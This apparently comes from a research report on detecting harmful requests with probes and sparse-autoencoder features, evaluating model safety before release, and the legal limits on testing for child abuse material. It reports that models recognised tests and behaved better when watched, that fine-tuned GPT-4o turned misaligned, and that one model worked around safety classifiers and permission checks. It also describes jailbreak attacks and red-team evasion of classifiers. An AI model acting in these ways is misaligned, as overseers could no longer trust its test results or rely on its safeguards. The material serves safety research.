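In a fourth test, which used unfamiliar prompts in eight tasks, the SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones. One SAE feature identified the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. On French prompts its AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not activate on the French phrase. A drug or fraud detector built on such a feature could fail when the user changed language.

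How well SAE probes compare also depends on the baseline. They beat standard probes only 2.2% of the time when both used the last token. Taking each SAE feature's maximum over the whole prompt raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues also let the standard probes use every token. They suggest that a weak baseline may explain an earlier Anthropic result that slightly favoured SAE features, though that result also came from a single dataset.

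Few of these tasks resemble safety monitoring. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a more direct test of detecting harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They labelled each request by what the user wanted, whether or not the model refused. The training set had 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and harmless ones from Alpaca.

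The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other collections, including one of harmless requests that models often refuse. The team also disguised some harmful requests and made others harmless by changing the task. In training, a prompt might ask only how many words a harmful sentence contained. The unfamiliar set used different changes, such as asking for synonyms of the sentence's key words. A detector that had learned to recognize only alarming words would fail on these prompts.

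Linear probes on the raw activations detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even in prompts unlike those in the training set. A single sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature couldn't fit even the training set. About 20 features together fit it and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

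Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. It did significantly worse on the unfamiliar prompts than a probe trained on the original activations, so the SAE had probably discarded information about harmful intent. They suggest that either the model has no single concept of harmful intent and the linear probe combines many weaker signals, or the model has the concept but the SAE failed to learn it.

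SAE features did help the team find and remove formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as a closing bracket at the end. The linear probes therefore trained on data that an SAE had helped to correct, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs. The team still reduced its work on SAEs because of the comparison's result and similar findings.

These studies are weaker evidence against using SAEs to find unknown features. A contributor to the forum discussion *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* argues that the results matter little to anyone who only wanted SAEs for that purpose. A tester could use an SAE to look for unexpected signals of harm, then train a probe for each one worth monitoring.

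### A defence that ignores feature labels

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi et al., 2026), a study from Apple and ETH Zurich, used SAE features to steer four open models, which made them more resistant to jailbreaks. This doesn't contradict the results above, because the study didn't test whether SAE features can detect harmful requests.

The team took harmful requests and embedded each one in text designed to defeat the model's safeguards. For every SAE feature, they measured the average strength over the words of the request, once alone and once embedded, and took the difference d. They discarded features that changed in more than 95% of pairs, which probably respond to formatting, and any whose median change was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They ranked the remaining features by

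R = |median(d)| / (standard deviation(d) + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A feature with a median change of 6 and a standard deviation of 3 scores about 2, while one with a median of 8 and a standard deviation of 8 scores about 1. The ranking therefore favours consistent changes over large ones. To defend the model, the team shifted the top features back towards their usual strengths.

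They compared this method with the same kind of steering on raw activations, choosing settings at which no measure of general ability fell by more than 10 points. On Qwen2.5 7B, the SAE version raised the safety score from 53 to 70 out of 100, while steering on raw activations raised it to 57. On Gemma 2 9B, the two methods were about equal, at 70.5 and 70.1.

This result is consistent with the success of linear probes. The SAE's decoder is linear, so adding a fixed amount aᵢ to each chosen feature always changes the activations by the same vector, Σ aᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the feature's vector. Assogba and colleagues show that developers can compute this vector once and then discard the SAE, which would otherwise make the steering step 13 to 29 times slower. The SAE helped them choose a good direction, but that direction was already available in the raw activations.

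OpenAI's moderation service, a text classifier, raised the safety scores to between 79 and 84 when used as a filter on the same attacks, while the SAE defence reached 63 to 74 at the 10-point limit. The SAE defence could score higher, but the model would lose more of its ability. The comparison favours the filter because it leaves out the harmless prompts the filter would block.

Most of the top features in the Llama model have labels unrelated to harm. The highest-ranked one concerns freedom of speech and assembly, which has some connection with safety, but others in the top 25 concern musicians, healthy drinks and Java code. The team ignored labels because it considers current automatic labelling too limited. It ranked features by how consistently they change when text surrounds the request, so the ranking does not favour features about harm.

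All 25 features were weaker in the embedded requests, and 19 did not activate at all. Assogba and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks often suppress features that the plain request would activate. However, 20 of the 25 features had an average strength between 10.7 and 11.0 on the plain requests, which would be a strange coincidence for features about such different subjects. These similar averages may share a cause, such as the request's position at the start of the user's message, which could also explain the drop. Placing the same requests after harmless text of equal length would test this.

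The defence also worked on attacks that rewrite the whole request, so the features respond to more than the particular texts used to find them. Still, a tester couldn't use the features' labels to explain why the defence works.

### Probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed probes that Google has since put into user-facing versions of Gemini. The experiments used activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and cybersecurity experts selected and labelled many of the examples.

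Long inputs were the main difficulty, because an ordinary linear probe scores every token and takes the average. For example, if harmful tokens score 6 and harmless ones score −1, a harmful request of 20 tokens would average 6, above an alarm threshold of 0. The same request inside 900,000 tokens of harmless code would average just above −1, so the probe would miss it.

The team's selected probe passes each token's activations through a small neural network, computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. A harmful passage therefore counts the same in a prompt of any length. But a longer prompt gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm. If each of 900,000 windows independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the prompt would have a 59% chance of at least one. Two of the team's other designs that relied on maximum scores flagged 44% and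 82% of long harmless prompts.

The table gives error rates in percent for two probes and for three Gemini models that the team instructed to classify the same prompts.

| Test prompts | Linear probe | Selected probe | 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary coding prompts | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.4 | 6.7 | 25.5 | 14.1 | 6.7 |
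| False alarms: harmless security conversations | 8.2 | 11.5 | 14.8 | 19.7 | 13.1 |
| False alarms: very long harmless prompts | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Missed: short harmful requests | 13.7 | 8.6 | 11.4 | 8.6 | 16.0 |
| Missed: harmful requests in very long prompts | 99.1 | 3.0 | 55.4 | 6.1 | 13.4 |
| Missed: conversations that turn harmful | 63.3 | 26.3 | 27.4 | 13.5 | 20.9 |

No detector was best on every kind of prompt. The selected probe and Flash missed the same share of short harmful requests. Compared with Flash, the probe missed half as many in very long prompts but about twice as many in conversations that turned harmful gradually. Its training data included such conversations but no very long prompts, so a better design made up for the lack of long training prompts. Training directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

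The best probes in Kramár and colleagues' paper can more safely be described as comparable to the language models Flash and Pro than as better. In the main table, Flash has a weighted overall error of 2.04% and Pro 2.21%, compared with 2.50% for the probe that the paper says outperforms all the language models and 2.64% for the selected probe. The table doesn't support that claim, though the uncertainty in these figures is large. Comparable performance is still impressive, since a probe costs over 10,000 times less to run.

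The two methods also work well together in a cascade, where the probe decides the clear cases and passes only uncertain ones to a language model. When the selected probe passed 8% of prompts to Flash, the combination had a lower error rate than either alone. Even a cascade with about a fiftieth of Flash's running cost did better than Flash alone, although the error bars overlap here too.

### Anthropic's two-stage system

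Anthropic's constitutional classifiers screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers train them on synthetic conversations generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The 2026 version by Cunningham and colleagues adds a linear probe that reads every layer of the guarded model and scores both the request and the answer as the model writes it.

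A conversation may start innocently and become harmful later, but its training label covers the whole exchange. Ordinary training would therefore push the probe to give the innocent opening a high score. The team reduced this problem by weighting each token t by

wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

where zₜ is the probe's score averaged over 16 tokens and τ is a constant, set to 1. If the opening scores −3 and a later passage scores 3, a token in the later passage gets about 400 times the weight. The probe can then give the opening a low score with almost no penalty. The averaging prevents a single odd token from stopping a harmless answer.

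The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to extract weapons information. They set each detector's threshold to refuse 0.1% of the real conversations in WildChat, a public collection. The probe missed harmful answers in about 1.4% of the exchanges. It did better than a small text classifier and almost as well as one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a model about three times the small classifier's size. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

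The probe and the Haiku classifier tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe checks every exchange, and the Haiku classifier runs only when the probe's score passes a threshold. The team compared this system with three earlier ones.

| System | Compute relative to the older system | Share of live traffic refused |
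|---|---|---|
| Older system: separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then Haiku classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The figures for the final system come from a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025, when the system ran without affecting users. Its probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage. The system used over 40 times less compute than the single classifier that checks the whole exchange, but would have refused slightly more traffic than either of the two systems before it.

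The false positive rate would be about 0.05% if every refused request was harmless. Some were presumably harmful, so this figure is an upper limit. It also covers only weapons, and a detector for fraud or drugs would face many more harmless requests on the same subject.

Probes used alone remain vulnerable to deliberate evasion, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that theirs are. Anthropic's combined system resisted evasion well. In about 1,700 hours of attempts, red-teamers found one serious weakness but no method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

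### Why most alarms can be false

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how rare harmful requests are. If a fraction p of requests is harmful, the detector catches a fraction r of them and it flags a fraction f of the harmless ones, then

share of alarms that are correct = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and the detector catches 95% of them. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful and 95 of those trigger an alarm. The other 999,900 are harmless, so the share of alarms that are correct depends mostly on the false positive rate.

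| False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

Catching more of the harmful requests barely changes this. With a 1% false positive rate, only 1% of a detector's alarms would be correct even if it caught all 100 harmful requests.

The selected Gemini probe caught 91.4% of short harmful requests and flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts. By the same calculation, if 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, only about 1.3% of the probe's alarms would be correct. For Flash, the share would be 3%. Anthropic's final system would refuse 500 requests in a million, and at the same rate of harmful requests, at most 100 of those refusals, or 20%, could be correct. The true rate is unknown and will vary between services.

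This is why a probe works better as a first stage than for making the final decision. Anthropic's probe sends 55,000 requests in a million for a second check, which is manageable, but refusing that many would be intolerable. Suppose two detectors each catch 95% of harmful requests and flag 1% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. If 100 of a million requests were harmful, the two together would catch 90 of them with only 100 false alarms, so 47% of the final alarms would be correct. If both made the same mistakes, the second would add nothing. How much the probe's errors differ from Haiku's therefore matters as much as how accurate either one is.

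### Hard harmless cases

An average false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for particular groups. Suppose messages from abuse survivors make up 0.5% of a service's traffic and its detector wrongly flags 10% of those messages. These errors would add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate.

The closest measured example is the Gemini study's set of harmless security questions, such as requests to explain past security breaches or check code for weaknesses. The selected probe flagged 6.7% of them, nearly ten times its rate on ordinary coding prompts, and Flash flagged 14.1%. Judging from these percentages, the set had about 149 questions, so the probe wrongly flagged about 10 and Flash about 21. The probe had trained on similar questions, while Flash had only written instructions, so the probe's advantage may come more from its training data than from access to activations.

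The team accepted these mistakes as a trade-off. When it set the alarm threshold, it weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a harmless security question. This keeps the total number of false alarms down, but security professionals get more of them than other users. The same weighting would be harder to justify if the affected users were survivors or people in a medical emergency.

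Questions about overdoses illustrate the problem for drug harm. A parent might ask how much of a medicine is dangerous for a child, or what to do when someone has taken too much. Some harmful questions mention the same drugs and quantities, so a feature for the subject will respond to both. A probe could learn signs of urgency or concern, but a person considering self-harm might send the same words as a worried parent. No detector can distinguish the two from that message alone, though earlier messages might help. Because a refusal could lead to a death, a flagged overdose question should get emergency guidance and a careful answer instead of a block.

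Requests for fraud-prevention training material can be hard to classify. A company may want an imitation scam email to teach its staff what to look for, and a fraudster could use the same email. The two requests differ only in their stated purpose, which the fraudster can lie about. Developers have to decide whether to allow such requests before they can label training examples, and the detector then learns their decision. A request for a list of warning signs is easier to classify because the answer is harmless.

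Survivors of child sexual abuse may describe what happened to them and ask how to report it or find support. Their messages share a subject with requests for sexual material about minors but have a different purpose. A feature that responds to the subject would flag both. The harmfulness direction might separate them, but the extra examples that improved Latent Guard's detection of such material don't show how it would classify survivors' messages.

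Measuring these errors requires a separate test set for each group, with harmful requests on the same subject for comparison. Each set needs several hundred messages, because a small one can show no false alarms by chance. Testers should keep these messages out of the training data, or the result would show only that the detector had learned those examples.

More varied harmless training data can reduce the errors. In preliminary experiments for the first version of Anthropic's system, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the team found harmless subjects that a classifier often refused, added them to the constitution and retrained the classifier, which lowered the false positive rate. Training on a list of harmless subjects also made the classifiers over 40% more robust against attacks. The team thinks this is probably because the classifiers learned to separate harmless requests from harmful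 ones more clearly, which allowed better alarm thresholds.

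## How do features inform red-teaming and tests before release?

Before developers release a model, they test it mainly by sending it prompts and grading the replies. Features can help testers explain a bad reply and find subjects that their prompts have missed. Anthropic has also used internal signals to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test.

### What the published scores measure

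Developers publish their test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. For drugs, fraud and child safety, they mostly measure two rates. The harmless response rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers safely. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests it refuses. Both rates depend only on the model's outputs, so a model that fails to recognise a dangerous request but gives a useless answer can score as well as one that recognises the danger and refuses.

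Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports a slightly lower harmless response rate on single requests than for Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. Child safety results were comparable for the two models, and Opus 5.5 rarely refused harmless requests. Anthropic reported high harmless response rates for Opus 5 and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

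According to *Section 8*, a published summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a separate test category for illegal and controlled substances with that model, earlier in 2026. It also merged its tests for the grooming and sexualisation of minors into one. Mythos Preview gave safe replies to 97.84% of harmful requests, about 1.4 percentage points lower than Claude Opus 4.6. This means Mythos Preview failed on about 22 of every 1,000 requests, compared with about 8 for Opus 4.6.

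Scores from different model cards are harder to compare because the test sets change. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 99.78% in November 2025, before the test had a drug category. If a model scores 99.5% on the old categories and 90% on drugs, making drugs a tenth of the test lowers its overall score by about one point, although the model hasn't changed. Good results in other categories can also keep the overall score high when a model does poorly on fraud.

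The difficulty of the prompts matters as much as their subject. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on that model's system card, notes that OpenAI builds its tests of disallowed content around the hardest cases. A model that scores 95% on such a set may fail less often in ordinary use than one that scores 99% on an easier set.

Over-refusal rates are now so low that a small absolute change can be a large relative one. Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, more than four times the 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the refusals concerned chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

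Results also depend on how the model is tested. In multi-turn conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It did better on claude.ai, Anthropic's public service, where the system prompt (instructions the developer places before every conversation) includes safety instructions.

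Anthropic had also reported that changes to the system prompt largely corrected the earlier Claude Mythos 5's weaknesses on self-harm and some areas of child safety. Since instructions don't alter a model's weights, the model must already have been able to handle many of those requests safely. The scores don't show whether the instructions helped it notice the harm or made it more willing to refuse.

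### Failing to recognise harm and failing to refuse

A model's rates of helping and refusing are sometimes informative when considered together. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) without the extra safeguards it has in production. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks most often and refused malicious ones least often.

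Suppose a model assigns each request a harm score and refuses anything above a threshold. Scores average 0 for harmless requests and 3 for malicious ones, and are normally distributed within each group with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 2, the model refuses 84% of malicious requests and 2.3% of harmless ones. Raising the threshold to 2.5 lowers these rates to 69% and 0.6%. If the threshold stayed at 2 but the model became worse at recognising harm, so that malicious requests averaged 2.5, it would also refuse 69% of malicious requests but would still refuse 2.3% of harmless ones.

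The results for Opus 5.5 look more like the first case, since refusals were low for both kinds of task. But this reasoning assumes a single scale of harm, and Park and colleagues' results are evidence against that assumption. Testers need measurements from inside the model to distinguish the two explanations more directly.

The table below sorts cases by the request, the harmfulness reading and the reply. It is original to this report and draws on research on harmfulness and refusal, but nobody has validated it as a whole. "Present" means the harmfulness reading is above a threshold that testers set on separate examples.

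| Request | Harm signal | Reply | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Present | Refused | The model recognised the harm and refused | Try other wordings and languages |
| Harmful | Present | Answered | Failure to refuse | Train or instruct the model to refuse such requests |
| Harmful | Absent | Refused | Something else triggered the refusal, or the reading missed the harm | Remove alarming words and repeat |
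| Harmful | Absent | Answered | Failure to recognise harm, or the reading missed it | Check the reading, then add varied examples of this harm |
| Harmless | Present | Refused | The model mistook the request for a harmful one | Add harmless examples on the same subject |
| Harmless | Present | Answered | False alarm in the reading, or a mistaken signal that did not cause refusal | Check what the reading responds to |
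| Harmless | Absent | Refused | Something other than perceived harm triggered the refusal | Look for a trigger in the wording |
| Harmless | Absent | Answered | Ordinary correct behaviour | None |

Testers should grade an answer before they call it a failure, because a model may answer a question about drugs safely without refusing, for example by giving medical advice.

Two models can have the same score and need different repairs. Suppose each answers 50 of 1,000 harmful requests about fraud, so both have a harmless response rate of 95%. In the first model, the harm signal is present for 45 of those 50 requests. It mostly fails to refuse requests it has detected as harmful, so more examples of refusal may help. In the second, the signal is present for only 5 of the 50. Because that model mostly fails to detect fraud, training it to refuse the requests it already detects would change little.

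Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that both patterns occur in real models. Their detector found a harm signal in nearly all the harmful requests that Llama 2 accepted, but in just over half of those that Qwen2 accepted.

An absent signal doesn't prove that the model failed to recognise the harm, because the reading makes mistakes too. If it detects a fraction s of the harm that the model recognises and gives a false signal for a fraction f of the rest, then the true share q of requests that the model recognised is

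q = (observed share − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the signal is present for 30 of 50 answered requests (60%) and f is 5%. If s is 95%, the model recognised about 61% of the requests, or 31. If s is 70%, it recognised about 85%, or 42. The number of recognition failures therefore falls from 19 to 8, even though the observed count is the same.

Nobody can measure s exactly because there is no independent record of what a model recognised. Reply inversion, in which testers ask the model whether a request could cause harm, is a reasonable substitute. Testers could also add the harmfulness direction to the model's activations for every request it wrongly answered. If the table's explanation is right, this should cause more new refusals where the signal was absent than where it was already present. Adding random directions of the same size would show how many of those refusals the disturbance alone could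 cause.

### Using features to find missing examples

The table can explain failures only on prompts that testers included. Features can also show which subjects are missing from a set of prompts. In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used features to fill gaps in the training data for a classifier of harmful requests. Their definition of harm includes drug crimes, financial crimes and the sexual abuse of children.

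They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, read the ten text fragments that activated each feature most strongly, summarised them and judged whether the feature was relevant to the definition. Two human annotators later checked a sample of the features it had selected and agreed that 84% were relevant and 5% were irrelevant. The other 11% were unclear.

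The team then compared two collections of text. One was an "anchor" set of 8,637 examples, drawn from public data that includes both ordinary requests and red-teaming prompts. The other was the smaller set they wanted to improve. If A is the set of relevant features active somewhere in the anchor set and B is the set active in the smaller one, the missing features are

M = A \ B

meaning everything in A that isn't in B. Suppose the anchor set activates features for drug sales, card fraud, phishing and burglary, and the smaller set activates only the one for burglary. M then contains the other three. The real comparison found 214 missing features.

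To fill the gaps, a language model wrote candidate prompts from the description of each missing feature. The team ran these through the SAE and picked one that activated the feature strongly and one that activated it weakly. They showed the language model the first as an example to follow and the second as an example to avoid, and asked it for more prompts. They kept only new prompts that activated the feature, which left 200.

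Prompts written using the pairs activated about 82% of the 214 missing features, compared with 70% when the language model worked from descriptions alone. But these figures count any activation above zero. With the threshold at 2, the share fell to 41%, so many features were only weakly active even after the team targeted them.

Li and colleagues tested the classifier on 2,853 real user messages from ToxicChat, of which 7.33% were harmful. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random ranking scores about 7%.

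They trained the classifier in two ways. One used a LoRA adaptor, a small file of weight changes that specialises an existing model. The other left the model unchanged and trained only a final layer that reads its activations, much like a probe.

| Training data | AUPRC with a LoRA adaptor | AUPRC with only the final layer trained |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 39.0% | 39.0% |
| Full human-labelled dataset | 49.6% | 44.3% |
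| Best competing method for generating data | 58.8% | 45.4% |
| Prompts for missing SAE features | 62.6% | 49.1% |

With LoRA, the gain over the baseline is almost 24 points, the study's most striking figure for this task. Some of that gain may come from the more flexible training method, because the baseline is the same in both columns. The lead over the best competing method, about 4 points in both columns, is a fairer measure. That lead is uncertain with LoRA, because the results for each of these two methods had a standard deviation of about 4 points. It is more convincing when only the final layer was trained, because those results varied by less than a point.

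A better test targeted randomly chosen features instead of the missing ones. This raised AUPRC to only 50.6%, 12 points lower than targeting the missing features. Clustering the raw activations and filling the emptiest clusters did worse still, at 45.6%. The benefit therefore seems to come from knowing which relevant features are missing, not just from adding varied text.

Li and colleagues used SAE features to choose training examples, and the finished classifier read ordinary activations. Their result is therefore consistent with the earlier finding that simple probes detect harmful requests better than SAE features do.

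Label errors reduced performance less than one might expect. Randomly reversing 20% of the relevance judgements lowered AUPRC with LoRA from 62.6% to 59.7%, and giving 20% of features another feature's description lowered it to 58.9%.

Features are specific to one model, but the prompts written to fill gaps found with Llama also helped other models. They raised AUPRC from 27.7% to 47.2% for a Mistral model and from 51.4% to 68.2% for Qwen2. Testers who find a gap in one model can therefore share the new prompts as text.

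The study's scores combine all kinds of harm, so they don't show whether the classifier improved on drugs or fraud. A feature labelled for drug use and sales was also strongly active on text about the history of a drug epidemic. If the new prompts for such a feature are all harmful, a classifier may learn to treat the subject itself as harmful. AUPRC wouldn't show how often the classifier then flagged prompts from patients or historians.

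Li and colleagues used this comparison to improve training data, but testers could also apply it to a test set. They would list the features that are active in past red-teaming attempts and check which ones their test prompts never activate. A score of 99% on fraud would mean less if no prompt had activated the features for identity theft. Any prompts they write to fill the gaps would have to stay out of the training data. Testers can't fill every gap, because the law limits what they may generate about the sexual exploitation of minors.

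Even with more prompts, the method will miss a new type of fraud that appears in neither collection, because it counts a feature as missing only if something in the anchor set activates it. Gaps can also remain after the first round. When the team examined the improved classifier, they found another 113 missing features, and filling those gaps raised AUPRC from 61.1% to 64.2%.

### Persona features

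Researchers can also compare two versions of a model instead of two sets of text. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further to give bad answers on one narrow subject starts to behave badly on unrelated ones.

The team trained versions of GPT-4o on incorrect advice in fields such as health or car maintenance. When asked about other topics, these versions sometimes expressed malicious aims or recommended crimes. The team ran the same prompts through the model before and after this training and used an SAE to find the features whose activity had risen most. They then changed those features one at a time to see which affected the behaviour.

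The most important feature was the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Raising it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and lowering it in the misaligned versions made such answers less common.

To see whether the feature could serve as a warning, the team trained models on different mixes of correct and incorrect advice. The feature was more active than normal in some models trained on data that was only 5% incorrect, but the output test found misalignment only when at least a quarter of the data was incorrect.

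A feature changed at a lower dose of bad data than it took for output tests to show a problem, though this doesn't mean it changed earlier in time. A model trained on data with 5% incorrect advice might never misbehave noticeably, in which case an alarm would be false. But the output test used a limited number of prompts, so it could have found no misalignment even if the model misbehaves at a low rate. Testing those models on many more prompts would help show which explanation is right.

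The researchers also knew which feature to look for, because they had identified it in models that already behaved badly before checking it in milder cases. A developer testing a new model would have to choose the features to watch in advance. Watching features before release is still practical, because developers often train a model further after its first safety tests. If a known warning feature becomes more active, they can repeat the output tests with more prompts. The repair may also take little extra training, since a few hundred examples of good answers restored normal behaviour in the misaligned GPT-4o models.

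### Does the model recognise a test?

An output test is reliable only if the model behaves in the test as it would in real use. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, and its scores would then overstate its safety. Researchers call recognising a test "evaluation awareness".

Testers can count how often a model's written reasoning mentions that a scenario looks artificial. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so this count could miss much of its awareness of being tested. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

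Anthropic described a more direct check in its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company compared internal features across the later stages of training and found that some related to fake or suspicious content had become more active on its test scenarios. It then reran the tests while suppressing representations of this kind. Misaligned behaviour became more common in some tests, which suggests that the model had been behaving better because it recognised that it was being tested.

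Anthropic repeated this kind of experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Suppressing the model's representations of evaluation awareness modestly increased some types of misaligned behaviour, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Claude Opus 4.6*, which quotes the system card. The system card for Mythos 5.1 also includes an analysis of the model's internals as one of its checks on whether the alignment assessment is reliable.

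These experiments also need a control with random directions. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs normally, 7% when evaluation awareness is suppressed, and 4% when a random direction of the same size is suppressed. Only 3 of the 5 extra points can be due to lower awareness. With 100 runs in each condition, those 3 points could easily be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 points.

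Suppression could also mislead because features for suspicious content may help a model recognise a scam as well as a test. If suppressing them made the model help a fraudster, the reason might be that it no longer noticed the fraud, rather than that it no longer noticed the test. Testers could check this by also suppressing the features on harmful requests copied from real use, with no signs of a test. If harmful replies increased as much on these requests as in the test, the change would have little to do with evaluation awareness.

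The published experiments concern misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving or working against the user, not the standard tests on drugs, fraud and child safety. The short, direct requests in those tests may give a model fewer signs that it is being tested than an elaborate scenario does, or they may look so unlike real messages that it recognises the test at once. Running the same experiments on these requests would show whether the model's scores depend on recognising the test.

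One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Blind spots in features and outputs

Critics can reasonably object that feature-based testing covers only the features testers have found, and that SAEs miss many rare subjects. If none of the known warning features activate, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model is safe, and a developer who treats it as strong evidence could be worse off than one who never checked the features. Li and colleagues could count 214 missing features only because the SAE had already learned them.

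Output tests are also limited because testers see only the replies to prompts they have tried. The system card for Mythos 5.1 has a section on potential blind spots in Anthropic's automated behavioural tests. Some failures are too rare for ordinary testing to catch reliably. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found that the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of outputs. Testers would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

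This reply doesn't hold if tests based on features miss the same harms as output tests. Testers who find features by running familiar harmful prompts will tend to find features for familiar harms, so they will miss a new type of fraud in both kinds of test. OpenAI's comparison of models before and after training is less prone to this problem because it ranks all of the SAE's features by how much they changed, including features nobody thought to look for. The comparison still depends on which prompts the researchers run and what the SAE has learned.

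Features are therefore more useful for deciding where to test next than for declaring a model safe. If a feature related to fraud becomes more active after further training, testers can write new fraud prompts and grade the replies. If it doesn't, they should still run the planned output tests.

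## How can models be tested for child sexual abuse material when producing it is a crime?

Red-teamers who get a model to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) commit a crime in the United States, the United Kingdom and many other countries, even when their aim is to make the model safer. Testers of image models can use lawful substitutes, such as checking separately whether a model can depict children and whether it can depict nude adults. These checks can show that a model is probably able to produce CSAM, but they are much weaker evidence that it can't.

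### Why ordinary red-teaming fails

To test whether a model will help with fraud, a red team sends it hundreds of prompts, grades the replies and passes the most revealing prompts to other testers. In *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) explain why little of this works for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The researchers are from Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology.

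Generating the material on purpose is illegal, so a tester who asks a model for it breaks the law if the model complies. This prevents testers from measuring how often a model fails, because estimating the rate takes many attempts and some may succeed.

Most countries ban CSAM, so testers can't share data, there is no standard evaluation set, and most organisations can't train or check a detector on real examples. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports that the US federal government authorises only the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) to handle the material. An engineer at Thorn told Mithani that when one of its models performs badly, his team has to wait for feedback from partners who are allowed to store and review CSAM.

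People who review the material risk trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder. Automated red-teaming reduces their exposure, and some review tools blur images. But Kale and colleagues note that image models are particularly vulnerable to prompts unlike those in their training data, so developers still need human testers.

Offenders face none of these limits. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Mithani that red-teamers work "with one hand tied behind their backs". Few companies discuss their testing publicly, possibly because they fear prosecution. Anthropic said in-house experts red-team its models for child sexual exploitation but did not describe their methods.

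### Liability in the United States

US federal law makes AI-generated CSAM generally illegal. In September 2025, Mithani found no federal protection for companies or researchers who test whether a model can produce it. In 2026, Kale and colleagues still described prompting a model for CSAM as a violation of US law. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its state possession law, but that exemption doesn't protect testers from federal law.

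A recent appeal ruling, *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), does little to help testers. Prosecutors charged Anderegg with producing, distributing and possessing sexual images of children, which they say he made with the image model Stable Diffusion. The trial court dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed. According to *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026), the appeal court held that the First Amendment protects private possession of AI-generated images at home if they depict no real person.

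A company's red team would have to produce the images at work and would probably share them with colleagues. The trial court had allowed the production and distribution charges to stand, and the appeal did not concern them. Testers also can't be sure in advance that an image won't resemble a real child, because image models learn from photographs of real people. Even the narrow protection may not last, since Lee invited the Supreme Court to reconsider the precedents behind it.

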